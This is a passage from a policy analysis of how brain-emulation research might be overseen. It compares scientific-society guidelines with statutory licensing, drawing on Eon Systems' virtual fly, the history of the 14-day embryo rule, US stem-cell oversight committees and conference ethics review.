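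Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) concedes much of this. A fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, but the company used only a few of them, and its staff chose by hand how strongly each one should affect movement. The activity in the visual system looks impressive on screen but was "somewhat decorative" because it had little influence on what the virtual fly did. The company says its results do not prove that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

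Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Brunton of the University of Washington and colleagues posted a preprint that illustrated the same point. They connected a simulated roundworm nervous system to a virtual fly body and used deep reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to make the fly walk. They called the result a "digital sphinx". The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* also quotes Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, who said that any random network connected to the body this way might produce a walking fly. Turaga said it was unclear whether Eon's model was more accurate than a random one, since Eon had not published the details.

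The Transmitter says Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, whereas Eon says it slightly modified existing controllers that had learned to imitate walking flies. On either account, the fly's walk is poor evidence that its brain model is faithful. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests checking whether a randomly connected network could produce the same behaviour. If it could, the behaviour does not depend on the animal's wiring.

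Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the fly was not a full copy and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. Critics thought Eon had claimed too much. Under a licensing law, companies would have an incentive to claim less, because they could avoid applying by calling an emulation a digital twin. The rules therefore cannot rely on the name that a team gives its model.

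### Tests of fidelity

Eon said in March 2026 that it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of brain emulations. It planned to ask for comments and to share the result in the "medium-term future". A company can usefully contribute to such a standard, but it should not make the final decision on one that determines whether its own work needs permission.

Charl Linssen and Randal Koene, who both work with Carboncopies, had already described what a standard might contain. Their 2025 paper, *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, defines fidelity as how closely an emulation's characteristics match the original's, and proposes measuring it at two levels.

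The first level is network activity. Testers would compare how often neurons fire, how long they pause between spikes, which ones fire together, and how the network responds to a stimulus. The second level is behaviour. Linssen and Koene are mainly interested in emulations of people, so they suggest standard psychological tests of memory, planning, language and other abilities. A zebrafish emulation would need different tasks, such as holding its position in moving water.

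At both levels the aim is a match rather than a high score. If a person has dyslexia, a faithful emulation should have it too. Testers would also need to check the tests themselves. For instance, two tests meant to measure the same ability should give results that agree.

The same wiring map could pass a test on one simulation setting and fail it on another. A computer advances a model in small steps of time, and if the steps are too large, the simulated neurons start to fire together in a way that real ones do not. A team that wanted to avoid a licence could therefore run its model with large steps and report that it was a poor copy.

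Linssen and Koene call for legal and ethical standards that include a minimum set of tests, but they acknowledge that it is unclear what scores would be good enough. Even a comprehensive set of tests would be necessary but not sufficient to establish fidelity. They also say there is no agreement about which capacities give an emulation moral status, so a committee could not tell from a high fidelity score whether an emulation can suffer.

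A more basic problem is that fidelity tests require running the model. If the first run needs permission, the test results come too late to decide whether the team should have applied. These tests would suit later decisions better, such as whether a team may move from ten simulated minutes to an hour.

### What an inspector could check

A society or an authority would do better to decide who must apply for permission using facts that someone can check before the model runs. The table lists four such facts, but none of them shows that a model can feel anything.

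| Fact | How an inspector could check it (illustration only) | What would still need interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron count | Count the neurons in the model and compare the total with the animal's | Whether two linked programs count as one brain |
| Source data | Ask which maps and recordings the team used, and compare the model's wiring with the map | How much a team can change before the model is no longer a copy |
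| Embodiment | Find out which neurons control a body, and what the body does without them | Whether a model without a body needs less scrutiny |
| Inputs that drive pain pathways | List the neurons that the experiment will stimulate, and compare them with those that carry injury signals in the animal | Whether other unpleasant inputs count |

Eon's fly shows why each fact needs interpreting. It combined a model of the whole brain, which uses the wiring of an adult fly, with a model of the visual system. According to Carboncopies, the visual model's makers started from a template of the fly's visual circuits and trained it to perform a task, so it does not copy one animal's brain. The company's software can also stimulate the neurons that respond to bitter tastes. Flies avoid bitter food, but that does not mean the taste hurts them.

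Source data is probably the most useful of the four facts, because it separates a copy of an animal's brain from a large model built from general knowledge. An inspector could easily check it if the team used a public map. If a company had made its own map, only a body with legal powers could insist on seeing it. Neuron count is simpler but easier to manipulate, since a team could leave out just enough neurons to fall below a threshold.

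Whether an emulation has a body or receives pain inputs depends more on the experiment than on the model, and a team could change either in an afternoon. Permission would therefore have to cover planned changes as well as the original design. A team could also avoid the check for pain inputs by stimulating neurons deep in the brain instead of the sensory neurons that detect injury, so a careful inspector would ask for a list of every neuron the experiment stimulates.

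### Who would interpret the facts

Under a society's guidelines, researchers would classify their own project first, and a local committee would check the classification. Two committees could easily disagree about whether a model that included 85% of a zebrafish's neurons needed review. The society could reduce the disagreement by including worked examples like those of Clark and colleagues in its guidelines, but it could not force a committee to follow them.

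Under a statute, an inspector would report the facts and a licensing committee would decide whether the project needed a licence. That decision would be binding unless the applicant appealed successfully. Judges would have the final say on what the law meant, and people other than the applicant might ask them to rule, as Quintavalle did. An animal-welfare charity, for example, could argue in court that an unlicensed project was an emulation. Supporters of a statute would see this access to the courts as a strength, but it could leave a laboratory unsure for more than a year whether it needed a licence.

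Suppose a law requires a licence for any model that follows the wiring map of a vertebrate's brain. A team then builds a zebrafish model without a map, by training a network on recordings of the fish's neurons until its activity matches theirs. A judge could ask Bingham's question and conclude that Parliament could not rationally have meant to leave the model out. But the judge would lack the agreement that made *Quintavalle* manageable, because experts would disagree about whether the model was an emulation. Parliament could avoid this by using broad wording, as Australia did, and letting the authority rule on particular models.

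The shortage of independent specialists would be a problem for either body. Before Eon released its fly, it approached Brunton and a colleague about a collaboration that never happened. Brunton had also reviewed several grant applications for similar projects. That experience would make Brunton an obvious adviser on Eon's next model, but a rival company might reasonably ask whether Brunton had a conflict of interest. A society would probably want such a person on its committee, whereas an authority could ask for a written review, as the HFEA did in the Niakan case.

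Neither a scientific society nor a licensing authority would need to settle whether Eon's present fly counts as an emulation. A society that used the illustrative categories for emulation would ask the company to report the project because it connects a whole-brain fly model to a virtual body. The illustrative licensing scheme covers only vertebrates and cephalopods, so the company would not need a licence even if the fly counted as an emulation.

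## Who changes the rules, and how fast?

Both answers about Eon's fly would have to change if scientists came to agree that insects feel pain. A society could move whole-brain fly models into a stricter category when it next revised its rules. Under a statute, a minister might be able to add insects by regulation, but only if Parliament had provided for that. Otherwise Parliament would have to find time to pass a new Act.

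The ISSCR and Britain's Parliament have both had to update rules on embryo research, so their records give some idea of how long each route takes.

| Year | ISSCR | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | | Parliament passes the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act |
| 2006 | Publishes its first guidelines | |
| 2008 | | Parliament amends the Act |
| 2015 | | Parliament approves regulations on mitochondrial donation |
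| 2016 | Revises the guidelines | |
| 2021 | Revises them again and stops prohibiting embryo culture past 14 days | |
| 2023 | | HFEA proposes reforms to the Act |
| 2024 | | HFEA recommends a 28-day limit |
| 2025 | Revises only the rules on embryo models | |
| 2026 | | The government leaves the reforms out of the King's Speech |

The society revised its rules after ten years, then after another five, then another four. Parliament took eighteen years to amend the Act and has not amended it again in the eighteen years since.

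The law is less rigid than the comparison suggests. Ministers can change some parts of it by regulation, which Parliament may approve or reject but normally can't amend. According to the HFEA, ministers have used regulations to change how long clinics may store eggs, sperm and embryos. They also used them to permit mitochondrial donation, which helps parents avoid passing on certain inherited diseases. Parliament created the power to do this in 2008 and approved the regulations in 2015. Ministers have no such power over the 14-day rule, so changing it requires amending the Act.

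### A limit that nobody could reach

Scientific American dates the first proposal of the 14-day rule to 1979, five years before the report of the Warnock committee, which is often credited with the rule. The rule was meant to stop research before an embryo reached an important stage of complexity, marked by the primitive streak. Science Focus reports that many scientists still support the limit because they think an embryo with a streak deserves some legal protection.

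Mary Warnock also had a practical reason for choosing a number of days. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records." At least a dozen countries, including Canada and South Korea, have since put the 14-day rule into law. In the United States it is a standard that guides researchers and reviewers.

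For decades the 14-day rule did not hold scientists back, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish that long. In 2016, two teams announced that they had come close. The ISSCR still describes growth past 14 days as technically impossible for now, whereas the HFEA wrote in 2023 that it was increasingly possible. The disagreement is hard to settle while the law in many countries forbids trying.

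Scientists want to try because they know little about the third and fourth weeks of development, when some miscarriages happen and some congenital conditions begin. After about 28 days, they can study tissue from miscarriages and terminations instead.

A cap on an emulation's simulated time would be as easy to check as the Warnock report's 14-day limit on embryo research. But nobody knows of an event ten minutes into a fish emulation, for example, that would correspond to the primitive streak. The cap would therefore be chosen only for convenience, and researchers would have a better case for raising it than they do with the 14-day limit. It would probably win easy agreement while no model could run that long, as the 14-day limit did when no one could culture embryos that long.

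### The society drops its prohibition

Robin Lovell-Badge, who runs a stem cell biology and developmental genetics laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute, chaired the task force that removed the ISSCR's prohibition in 2021.

The society attached conditions, which remain in the current text. The society calls on national academies, academic societies, funders and regulators to lead public conversations about longer culture. If the work has "broad public support" in a country and is legal there, a specialised review could consider whether a project's aims justify the extra time. The recommendation does not specify how to measure public support or who decides whether a country has it, and it sets no new upper limit.

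Critics saw researchers loosening their own limit, and the timing helps their case. Scientists accepted the rule when they could not break it, and their society dropped the prohibition five years after they came close to doing so. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Stem cell guidelines open door to more permissive research on human embryos* (2021) reports that a task force of scientists and ethicists drafted the change and that the guidelines are not legally enforceable.

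"We're not simply giving green lights for people to do this research," Lovell-Badge told Scientific American. He expected regulators to review a project more strictly the longer it planned to grow an embryo. BioNews quotes his comment in *Nature* that applying the guidelines "will demand extensive public engagement". BioNews also notes that the change did not affect British law.

This reply is stronger for Britain, where an Act of Parliament sets the limit and a society can only suggest a new one, than for the United States. The American limit is just a professional standard that depends heavily on the society's guidelines, and the new recommendation does not stop a local committee from deciding for itself that the public is supportive.

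The society can quickly close gaps in its rules as well as relax them. In 2025 it tightened its rules on embryo models, which the HFEA had no power to regulate at the time.

### The HFEA asks for 28 days

The HFEA first publicly discussed specific reforms in 2020, and the pandemic then delayed its work. In November 2023 it published fifteen proposals. The last, to "future proof" the Act, would let ministers change limits such as the 14-day rule by regulation, with Parliament's approval. The HFEA did not want people to think it was "writing its own rules", so it suggested reporting regularly to a parliamentary committee.

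Opponents of embryo research objected to using regulations instead of a Bill. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *A briefing on the Human Fertilisation & Embryology Authority (HFEA) consultation* warned that the plan would allow experiments on embryos with no time limit, "subject only to secondary legislation" (regulations). In its final report, the HFEA insisted on keeping a clear limit, so it did not ask for the outcome the centre feared most. But the centre was right about the procedure, because MPs usually have less time to debate regulations than a Bill.

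In 2023 the HFEA declined to recommend a new limit to replace the 14-day one because it had not asked the public about the merits of a new limit, but it changed its position a year later. The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 November 2024* (2024) show that fourteen members took part, nine of them lay people. Its scientific advisers had already agreed there was a case for going past 14 days, and most wanted a new upper limit, but they did not recommend a number. Members knew that the Health Council of the Netherlands had proposed 28 days in 2023.

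A "clear majority" of members agreed to recommend changing the law to set a fixed limit of 28 days, though the minutes do not give the count. A team that wanted to go past 14 days would have to meet specific criteria and ask for the shortest time its research required. The HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, announced the recommendation at a conference. According to BioNews (2024), he said Parliament would have to change the wording about the primitive streak too, because the streak's appearance also ends an experiment.

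The HFEA can only advise on changes to the law. According to papers for its May meeting (HFEA, 2026), Lucy Chappell, the health department's chief scientific adviser, had agreed to consider how to take the reforms forward. The King's Speech that month, which set out the government's planned laws, did not mention the reforms. The HFEA's chair, Julia Chain, told members this was disappointing.

In the House of Lords on 4 June, Ruth Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, asked for a select committee and a draft Bill, and suggested that ministers might at least get the power to extend the 14-day limit by regulation (Hansard, 2026). She also acknowledged the risk that legislators would "pile in with restrictions" once they had an Act in front of them. That risk gives researchers and regulators a reason to put up with an outdated law.

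Meanwhile the Nuffield Council on Bioethics had been reviewing the rule since early 2025 to inform any reform. In *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, the council promised a final report in mid-2026, which it later moved to the autumn. In early December it was still updating *Public dialogue*, its web page of materials from the review, and the final report did not appear to be out. Ten years after embryo culture came close to the limit, Britain had a recommendation for a new limit but no Bill.

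### Asking the public

The ISSCR's condition of broad public support requires somebody to find out what the public thinks. British organisations have tried this in several ways.

The HFEA's open consultation from February to April 2023 drew about 6,800 responses. Right To Life UK, which campaigns against embryo research, said the HFEA had ignored "overwhelming opposition" in the results. Anyone can answer an open consultation, and campaigners can urge their supporters to do so. The results therefore show how strongly some people feel but are a poor guide to how many agree with them.

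A second method is to choose a small group that resembles the population, teach them about the subject and let them discuss it. The Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a research programme funded by Wellcome, did this in 2023 with 70 people over 15 hours. According to Science Focus, participants met scientists, ethicists, policymakers and people who had donated embryos. Most supported extending or modifying the 14-day rule if the new law was robust and respected the embryo. They worried that changing the rule might lead to genetic engineering of people, and they wanted embryo models to be regulated.

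The scientists behind the dialogue hoped it would prompt a review of the rule. Lovell-Badge, who co-chaired its oversight group, called the result "a strong pointer" but said there was not yet "any mandate to make a change". The HFEA was more confident a year later, when it concluded from surveys and public dialogue that the public would support an extension if regulation was robust.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics held a larger dialogue. Its *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026) describes a group of more than 100 people, chosen from a survey company's panel to reflect the population, who spent 25 hours in six sessions, four of them online. Another 135 people joined separate conversations, including some from groups that medical research tends to overlook.

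Participants used nine fictional scenes to consider three possible approaches to the limit. In one scene, a father and daughter disagree about embryo research and their Christian faith.

By late April the organisers had found strong agreement on values between the two parts of the dialogue. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026) records that overseers asked whether people had changed their minds during the dialogue, and advised the organisers to include the views of participants who wanted a lower limit or none.

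Such dialogues are better evidence than a poll on a subject few people have thought about, but participants learn from materials that the organisers choose. Wellcome paid for the 2023 dialogue and also funds the Nuffield review. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that Wellcome has long supported developmental biology, which would benefit from a longer limit. The council has hired independent evaluators, which should help guard against bias.

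Emulation would be a harder subject for this method. Many people have experienced IVF or miscarriage, themselves or through a relative, but nobody has experience of an emulated animal. Participants would depend heavily on whoever wrote the briefing, and experts who disagree about whether software can feel would first have to agree on the briefing's text.

### What a slow law protects

The ISSCR and the HFEA both thought that some research should go beyond the 14-day limit, and the HFEA cited the society's change in its own case for reform. The society could change its limit itself, but the HFEA had to persuade ministers and Parliament. So for anyone who wants protection from insiders, whether the body that reviews projects can also change the limit matters more than whether it is public or private.

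Parliament's slowness does not always favour people who want stricter control of embryo research. It has kept the 14-day rule in place, but it has also left the HFEA without the power to fine clinics and left embryo models outside the Act.

An emulation statute would go out of date faster than the embryo law. If Parliament passed one in 2028 and took as long to amend it as it took with the embryo law, the first amendment would come in 2046. A law that listed neuron counts or types of model would probably fail to cover much of what laboratories were doing by the 2040s.

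Parliament could set out the protected species, the cap on simulated time and the prohibited experiments in the Act, and let ministers change them by regulation after a public dialogue. A society or an authority could then update the technical descriptions without asking Parliament. Changes to the rules in the Act would still depend on a minister willing to make them.

A scientific society working without a statute could commit to relaxing its rules only with the consent of a panel on which outsiders had a majority, while remaining free to tighten them at any time. The ISSCR's demand for broad public support is a weak version of this idea. Under such a commitment, a mistaken restriction would be hard to remove. If emulations feel nothing, patients would wait longer for treatments because of the mistake.

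### Who would speak for an emulation?

An embryo cannot object to an experiment, but churches and campaign groups have objected on behalf of embryos since before the 1990 Act. Embryo donors must also give informed consent, and the HFEA's inspectors check that they have.

An emulated fish has no donor and no movement to defend it. Animal-welfare charities are the most likely to take up the cause, but they might be conflicted, because their supporters joined to protect living animals and emulating a mouse could spare many living mice from experiments.

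The ISSCR's review committees would not fill this gap. The ISSCR wants the community members on these committees to be impartial and to know the needs of patients who could benefit from the research, but no member is assigned to argue for the embryo. A neuroscience society that copied this design might appoint someone who understood the needs of people with Parkinson's disease but nobody to consider the fish.

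No HFEA member has that task either. But the Act's restrictions reflect the view that a human embryo has a special status, and members discussed that status before voting for a 28-day limit. An emulation statute could also give certain emulations a special status, and could let an animal charity appeal against a licence, as an applicant can appeal against a refusal.

Either a scientific society or a licensing authority could appoint one member to argue that the emulation might be suffering and that a simpler experiment would be enough. The advocate would need to understand the models but come from outside the applicants' field. Someone who has assessed pain in living fish and has never built an emulation might be a good choice.

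### When a regulator gets close to its field

A few people can influence every stage at which the rules might change. This problem is less obvious than reviewers' conflicts of interest, and the ISSCR's rule that reviewers must disclose those conflicts does not address it. Lovell-Badge chaired the ISSCR's task force in 2021, co-chaired the oversight group for the 2023 dialogue and sat on the HFEA's advisory group on law reform. Peter Rugg-Gunn was the scientific lead for the programme that ran the 2023 dialogue and later joined the group overseeing the Nuffield Council's dialogue.

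Organisers naturally invite people who know the subject, and both groups had other kinds of members. But the society's revision, the public dialogue and the HFEA's recommendation are not fully independent judgements in favour of change, though they look it. The overlap would probably be greater in emulation because it has so few specialists.

A statutory authority has its own version of the problem, regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the businesses it regulates. Some facts about the HFEA raise this concern. Four of the fourteen members at the November 2024 meeting declared interests in the fertility sector. One of them, Tim Child, worked at an IVF company and chaired the scientific committee whose views he presented before the vote on 28 days. About 95% of the HFEA's income comes from activities it charges for. When 97% of attendees were satisfied with an April 2026 event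 for clinic leaders, Chain took this as a sign of a "strong and trusted relationship" with the sector.

Most of the evidence suggests otherwise. Fertility clinics have little to gain from experiments on three-week-old embryos, so the declared interests were only loosely related to the vote. At the same meeting, members agreed to seek fines, formal warnings and lower thresholds for suspending a licence, which clinics were unlikely to have asked for. In the year to March 2026 the HFEA carried out 11 extra inspections because of whistleblowing, complaints or other concerns.

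Robert Winston, a fertility specialist who helped develop embryo testing, complained of the opposite problem in the Lords debate. He said that HFEA inspectors had called his laboratory the best they had ever visited, but that a different team gave it a terrible review the following year although nothing had changed. He believed that some of the second team were in private practice and jealous. He said the review had driven a leading embryologist out of embryo research. This is one man's account of an old dispute, but the danger is real in a small field, where the only people qualified to inspect a laboratory may be its rivals.

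An authority that licensed only emulation would be more exposed to both dangers than the HFEA is. With six laboratories to supervise, it would lose much of its purpose if two closed, and its inspectors would probably have trained in one of the six. The Home Office would depend less on the field, because most of its licences would still be for experiments on living animals.

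## Would universities be bound?

If an emulation authority had only six laboratories to supervise, most of them would probably be in universities, at least at first. A licensing law would bind them, but a society's guidelines would do so only if a funder or employer required compliance. American stem cell research is the best test of whether funders and employers will require it.

### The American stem cell committees

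American universities already had institutional review boards (IRBs) for research on people when scientists began to work with human embryonic stem cells. *Responsible Oversight of Human Stem Cell Research* gives examples of questions beyond those boards' expertise, such as whether scientists needed eggs and embryos to make new cell lines, and whether human stem cells in an animal's brain might give the animal human characteristics.

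The US National Academies advise the government on science but cannot make rules. Their *Guidelines for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2005) still led universities to set up separate committees, usually called ESCRO (embryonic stem cell research oversight) committees. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* notes that no federal rule requires universities to oversee embryo research, although the Food and Drug Administration reviews work intended for treatment.

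Universities set up stem cell research oversight (SCRO) committees even though the National Academies' guidelines calling for them were voluntary. *IRBs can learn from the experiences of early SCROs* (2007) reported that a growing number of institutions were forming these committees. The National Academies' *The Emerging Field of Human Neural Organoids, Transplants, and Chimeras* (2021) describes the academies' guidelines and those of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) as "widely followed" by institutions that do this research. However, the academies were judging their own guidelines, and they acknowledged that there was very little information about how the committees work. Nobody appears to have measured how often researchers comply with the ISSCR's guidelines.

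Some states made the committees a condition of funding. The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), a state funder of stem cell research, requires every institution it funds to have one. New York has a similar rule for state-funded research, so a university in either state could lose its state grants if it ignored the guidelines.

A rule enforced through funding does not bind institutions that don't need the money. Canada has controlled animal experiments this way since 1968. *Protecting Canada's Lab Animals* notes that the national guidelines bind institutions that take money from the main research councils, while a drug company that takes none can decline to join. However, the National Academies say that many American institutions without federal funding still follow the federal policy on laboratory animals.

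### One set of guidelines, several kinds of committee

Universities set up their committees in different ways. The University of Miami (2019) lets its committee judge a project's scientific merit and approve it, require changes or refuse it. Florida State University's vice president for research decided that the restrictions set by NIH, the main American funder of medical research, were enough for projects that NIH funds (*Stem Cell Research*). Other projects may need further review, depending on their funders' requirements. NIH's committee for its own laboratories keeps registries and leaves scientific review to other boards.

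Some variation is deliberate. CIRM set standards for committees to meet and left them to work out how, because nobody had much experience of overseeing the field. But this means a scientist refused by one university might have been approved by another.

Oregon Health & Science University probably shows how thorough a university can be. According to *Limitations of gene editing assessments in human preimplantation embryos*, its stem cell committee and its IRB reviewed applications together, and the university convened two more panels to examine the science and ethics of the study. It kept the panel members' names from the research team. This protected the members from pressure, but it would make it hard for an outsider to check for conflicts of interest. When the HFEA decided on Kathy Niakan's similar work in London, it published the names of the people who made the decision.

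Greely (2013), in *Assessing ESCROs*, evaluated what he called a "truly remarkable experiment in applied research ethics". Lomax, in *CIRM Supporting a Remarkable Experiment in Research Ethics*, reports that Greely suspected the ESCRO committees had prevented abuses, and suggested handing their daily work to existing boards. Lomax, who worked for CIRM, disagreed and cited cases in which committees had acted to enforce CIRM's rules. Both opinions are informed, but neither man had a comparison group of universities without committees.

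A committee has more power over researchers when it controls something they need. UMass Chan's *Human Embryo and Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research* (2022), a draft policy, would let investigators use embryonic stem cells only after a committee had approved evidence of where the cells came from. *TFAP2A+ embryonic progenitor cells undergo fate diversification*, a 2025 paper, reports that a bank at the University of California, Los Angeles, supplied the cells it used after a committee had approved the research. Emulation research has no equivalent control while anyone can download the wiring maps. A repository that held a mouse map could ask for proof of approval before releasing it, but this would restrict researchers only if no public copy existed.

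### Research that reaches no committee

Rules about living subjects mostly determine what university committees review. The National Academies explain that the Common Rule, the main American regulation on human research, applies to federally funded work that involves contact with a living person or uses identifiable information or tissue. The policy on animal research funded by NIH and its sister agencies covers live vertebrates. The Animal Welfare Act applies regardless of who funds the research, but it excludes rats and mice bred for research. None of these rules covers a simulated mouse built from published data.

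Britain has a similar gap, since a modeller who works only from downloaded data needs no licence under the 1986 animal law or the Human Tissue Act.

Even an emulation of a person might not need review in the United States. Mapping destroys the brain, so the donor will be dead before anyone builds the model, and the Common Rule does not cover tissue from the dead. A review board would have to review any recordings made while the donor was alive, but once a laboratory had removed the donor's identity from the data, other researchers could use them without going back to a board. A faithful emulation might remember its donor's name and so could identify the donor, but the rule protects only living people.

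A university could close the gap without legislation by widening a committee's remit. The animal committee is one candidate, because its members are used to asking how much an experiment hurts and whether it needs so many animals, though they would need help to understand the models. Greely's critics would probably prefer a specialised committee. One of them, Julie Aultman of Northeast Ohio Medical University, warned that without specialised oversight a small university could not support promising new programmes. But very few universities will have more than one emulation group, so a regional committee might make more sense than one on every campus.

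### What journals and conferences can refuse

A journal can refuse a paper whose authors did not get approval. But by the time the editor sees the paper, the experiment is over, and any suffering by the emulation has already happened. The threat of rejection works only if researchers consider it before they run the experiment. Preprints weaken the threat because they let colleagues discuss and build on results before any editor has seen them.

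Computer scientists already have a form of ethics review at this late stage. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, also accepts papers on modelling the brain. Its technical reviewers and the chairs who supervise them can flag a paper for ethics review. The ethics reviewers describe the risks and suggest changes, but only the main committee can accept or reject the paper (NeurIPS, 2026). The committee may reject a paper for a gross violation of the conference's code of ethics, and in such cases it has invited authors to revise and resubmit.

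The latest published figures for NeurIPS appear to be from 2024, when reviewers flagged 958 papers, or 5.48% of submissions, up from 502 the year before. The conference had 377 ethics reviewers to deal with them (NeurIPS, 2024). Rejections are much rarer than flags. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, note one rejection on ethical grounds at NeurIPS in 2021, along with several conditional acceptances. For a language-processing conference, ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) count 391 flagged papers, of which 75 seemed to need a full ethics review. The ethics committee recommended rejecting four.

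Reviewers also flag the wrong papers. The chairs checked 115 papers that reviewers had flagged in 2022 without naming a specific concern, and found no apparent ethical problem in 103 (NeurIPS, 2022). They also searched for terms such as "facial recognition" and found papers with clear problems that nobody had flagged (NeurIPS, 2022). Nobody is likely to search for simulated pain. The list of concerns in NeurIPS (2023) includes privacy, discrimination and harmful applications, but not harm to the system that a researcher has built.

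Nishi and colleagues also tested whether flags change research. They used another machine-learning conference, ICLR, because it publishes its reviews and rejected papers, and traced 446 flagged papers that were withdrawn or rejected there and later appeared elsewhere.

| What the authors changed after the flag | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly how they described or discussed it | 153 |
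| Procedures, methods or both | 76 |

In 83% of cases, the methods and procedures that caused the concern stayed the same. Some authors made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. The study cannot count researchers who abandoned a project because of a flag, so it may understate the effect. It includes interviews with only three researchers, one of whom called peer review closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the work.

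Rejection is also common in this field. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of main-track submissions in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). A modeller whose paper was rejected on ethical grounds could send it to the next conference, as most rejected authors do. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and want conferences to review ethics before a project is finished. An emulation society could do both with one register, if conferences agreed to check it.

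Asking authors to classify their own work takes less work, but they may not take it seriously. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined the ethics and reproducibility checklists for 3,214 papers accepted by a language-processing conference in 2025. When authors admitted to not following a recommended practice, 44.9% of their explanations were empty, too brief or otherwise poor. About 6% of checklists contradicted themselves. The conference accepted papers despite these flaws. If journals asked for an emulation project's category, an editor would have to check the answer with the committee that approved the project.

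### Three projects under way

Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced the largest new project of this kind in November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the Digital Brain Project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. In the first round, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, do memory tasks and describe what they experienced. One type of scanner will locate brain activity to within a millimetre, and another will time it to the millisecond. The team will train an AI model to predict this activity.

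The model will not copy anyone's wiring, so it counts as a simulation. The team hopes it will reveal brain activity in more detail than the scans do, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings" (Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, *Stanford Digital Brain Project*, 2026). If it does, reviewers may have to decide whether a model can come close to an emulation without a wiring map.

The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife, Mary, and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are paying for the Stanford project, so a public funder would have little influence over it. Stanford still employs the researchers and can impose its own conditions. Its institutional review board would normally review the scanning, because the volunteers are living people, but it would have no obvious reason to review later experiments on the model.

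The institute intends to make its data and models freely available to researchers worldwide, with controlled access to some of the data. Stanford could require applicants for the controlled data to get ethical approval for their own experiments, but it could not impose this condition on people who used only the public releases.

Andreas Tolias and colleagues, another Stanford group, modelled part of a mouse's visual cortex by recording neurons while mice watched action films and training a model on the recordings. Weiler reports in *Building AI simulations of the human brain* that the model can predict how the neurons would respond to images the mice never saw. In a wider effort, described in Stanford's *The Enigma Project*, the group trains models with about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on vision, neural activity and behaviour together. An animal committee would oversee the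 recordings but not later experiments on the model.

The team built the Fugaku simulation of the whole mouse cortex from databases, not from recordings of one set of animals. The Allen Institute gets most of its support from the Fund for Science and Technology, so that fund could make specialised review a condition of its money without waiting for a government. A supercomputing centre that allocates time by application could also ask for a committee's approval, though this would matter less as smaller machines became able to run the same model.

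### One pain experiment, two gates

Suppose a modeller at a British university wins a Medical Research Council grant to simulate the whole mouse cortex from public databases. The modeller plans to stimulate the neurons that would receive injury signals if a mouse burned its paw, and see which simulated painkillers reduce the response. Today this would not require an animal licence. The grant's reviewers would know about the experiment, but the university's ethics committee might not.

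Under the illustrative categories for emulation, the model itself would only be reportable, but a committee could reasonably treat the pain input as a reason for specialised review. The illustrative licensing scheme would not cover the project, because it applies to emulations of whole brains and this is a cortex built from general data. Parliament would have to extend the law to large vertebrate models that receive pain signals, and the table assumes that it has done so.

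| Step (illustration only) | Society gate | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Applying for the grant | The funder would know, and could refuse the money | The funder would know, and could hold back the money until the licence arrived |
| Asking permission | The committee would know if the modeller reported the plan; it could refuse, and the university could enforce the refusal | The authority would know if the modeller applied; it could refuse, subject to appeal |
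| Adding the pain input and running the model | Only the modeller's group would know; the committee could intervene at the next progress report | The group would know, and inspectors could read the record later; the authority could suspend the licence |
| Posting a preprint | Anyone could know; the committee could complain to the university, but the runs would be over | Anyone could know; the authority could investigate an unlicensed run |
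| Submitting to a journal | The editor would know, and could reject the paper | The editor would know, and could ask for the licence number |

An honest modeller would have much the same experience with a society's committee as with a licensing authority, though the committee might be quicker and the authority would offer a proper appeal. A modeller who applied for money to simulate the cortex and added the pain input later could deceive both, at least for a while. Students and technicians in the group would be most likely to notice. With a statute, they would know whom to tell, but a society would have to make sure each university had someone to receive complaints.

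The two systems differ more after a refusal. The university could discipline a modeller who ignored its committee, and the Medical Research Council could turn down the next application. For most academics that is a serious threat, perhaps nearly as serious as prosecution, but it works only if the university is willing to punish a scientist who brings in grants. The modeller could also ask a collaborator at another British university to submit the same plan to its committee, which might approve it. A national authority would not allow this, though neither system could stop a collaborator abroad from running the experiment with public data.

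The modeller could also resign and join a start-up. The university's rules and the grant conditions would then no longer apply, but the modeller would still need a licence.

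## Would companies be bound?

A modeller who left a university for a start-up could join one that already aims to emulate whole animals. Eon Systems, the San Francisco company behind the virtual fly of March 2026, plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Such a start-up answers mainly to its investors, so it is a good test of what a society's rules could do without the backing of grants or a university.

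### How the fly works

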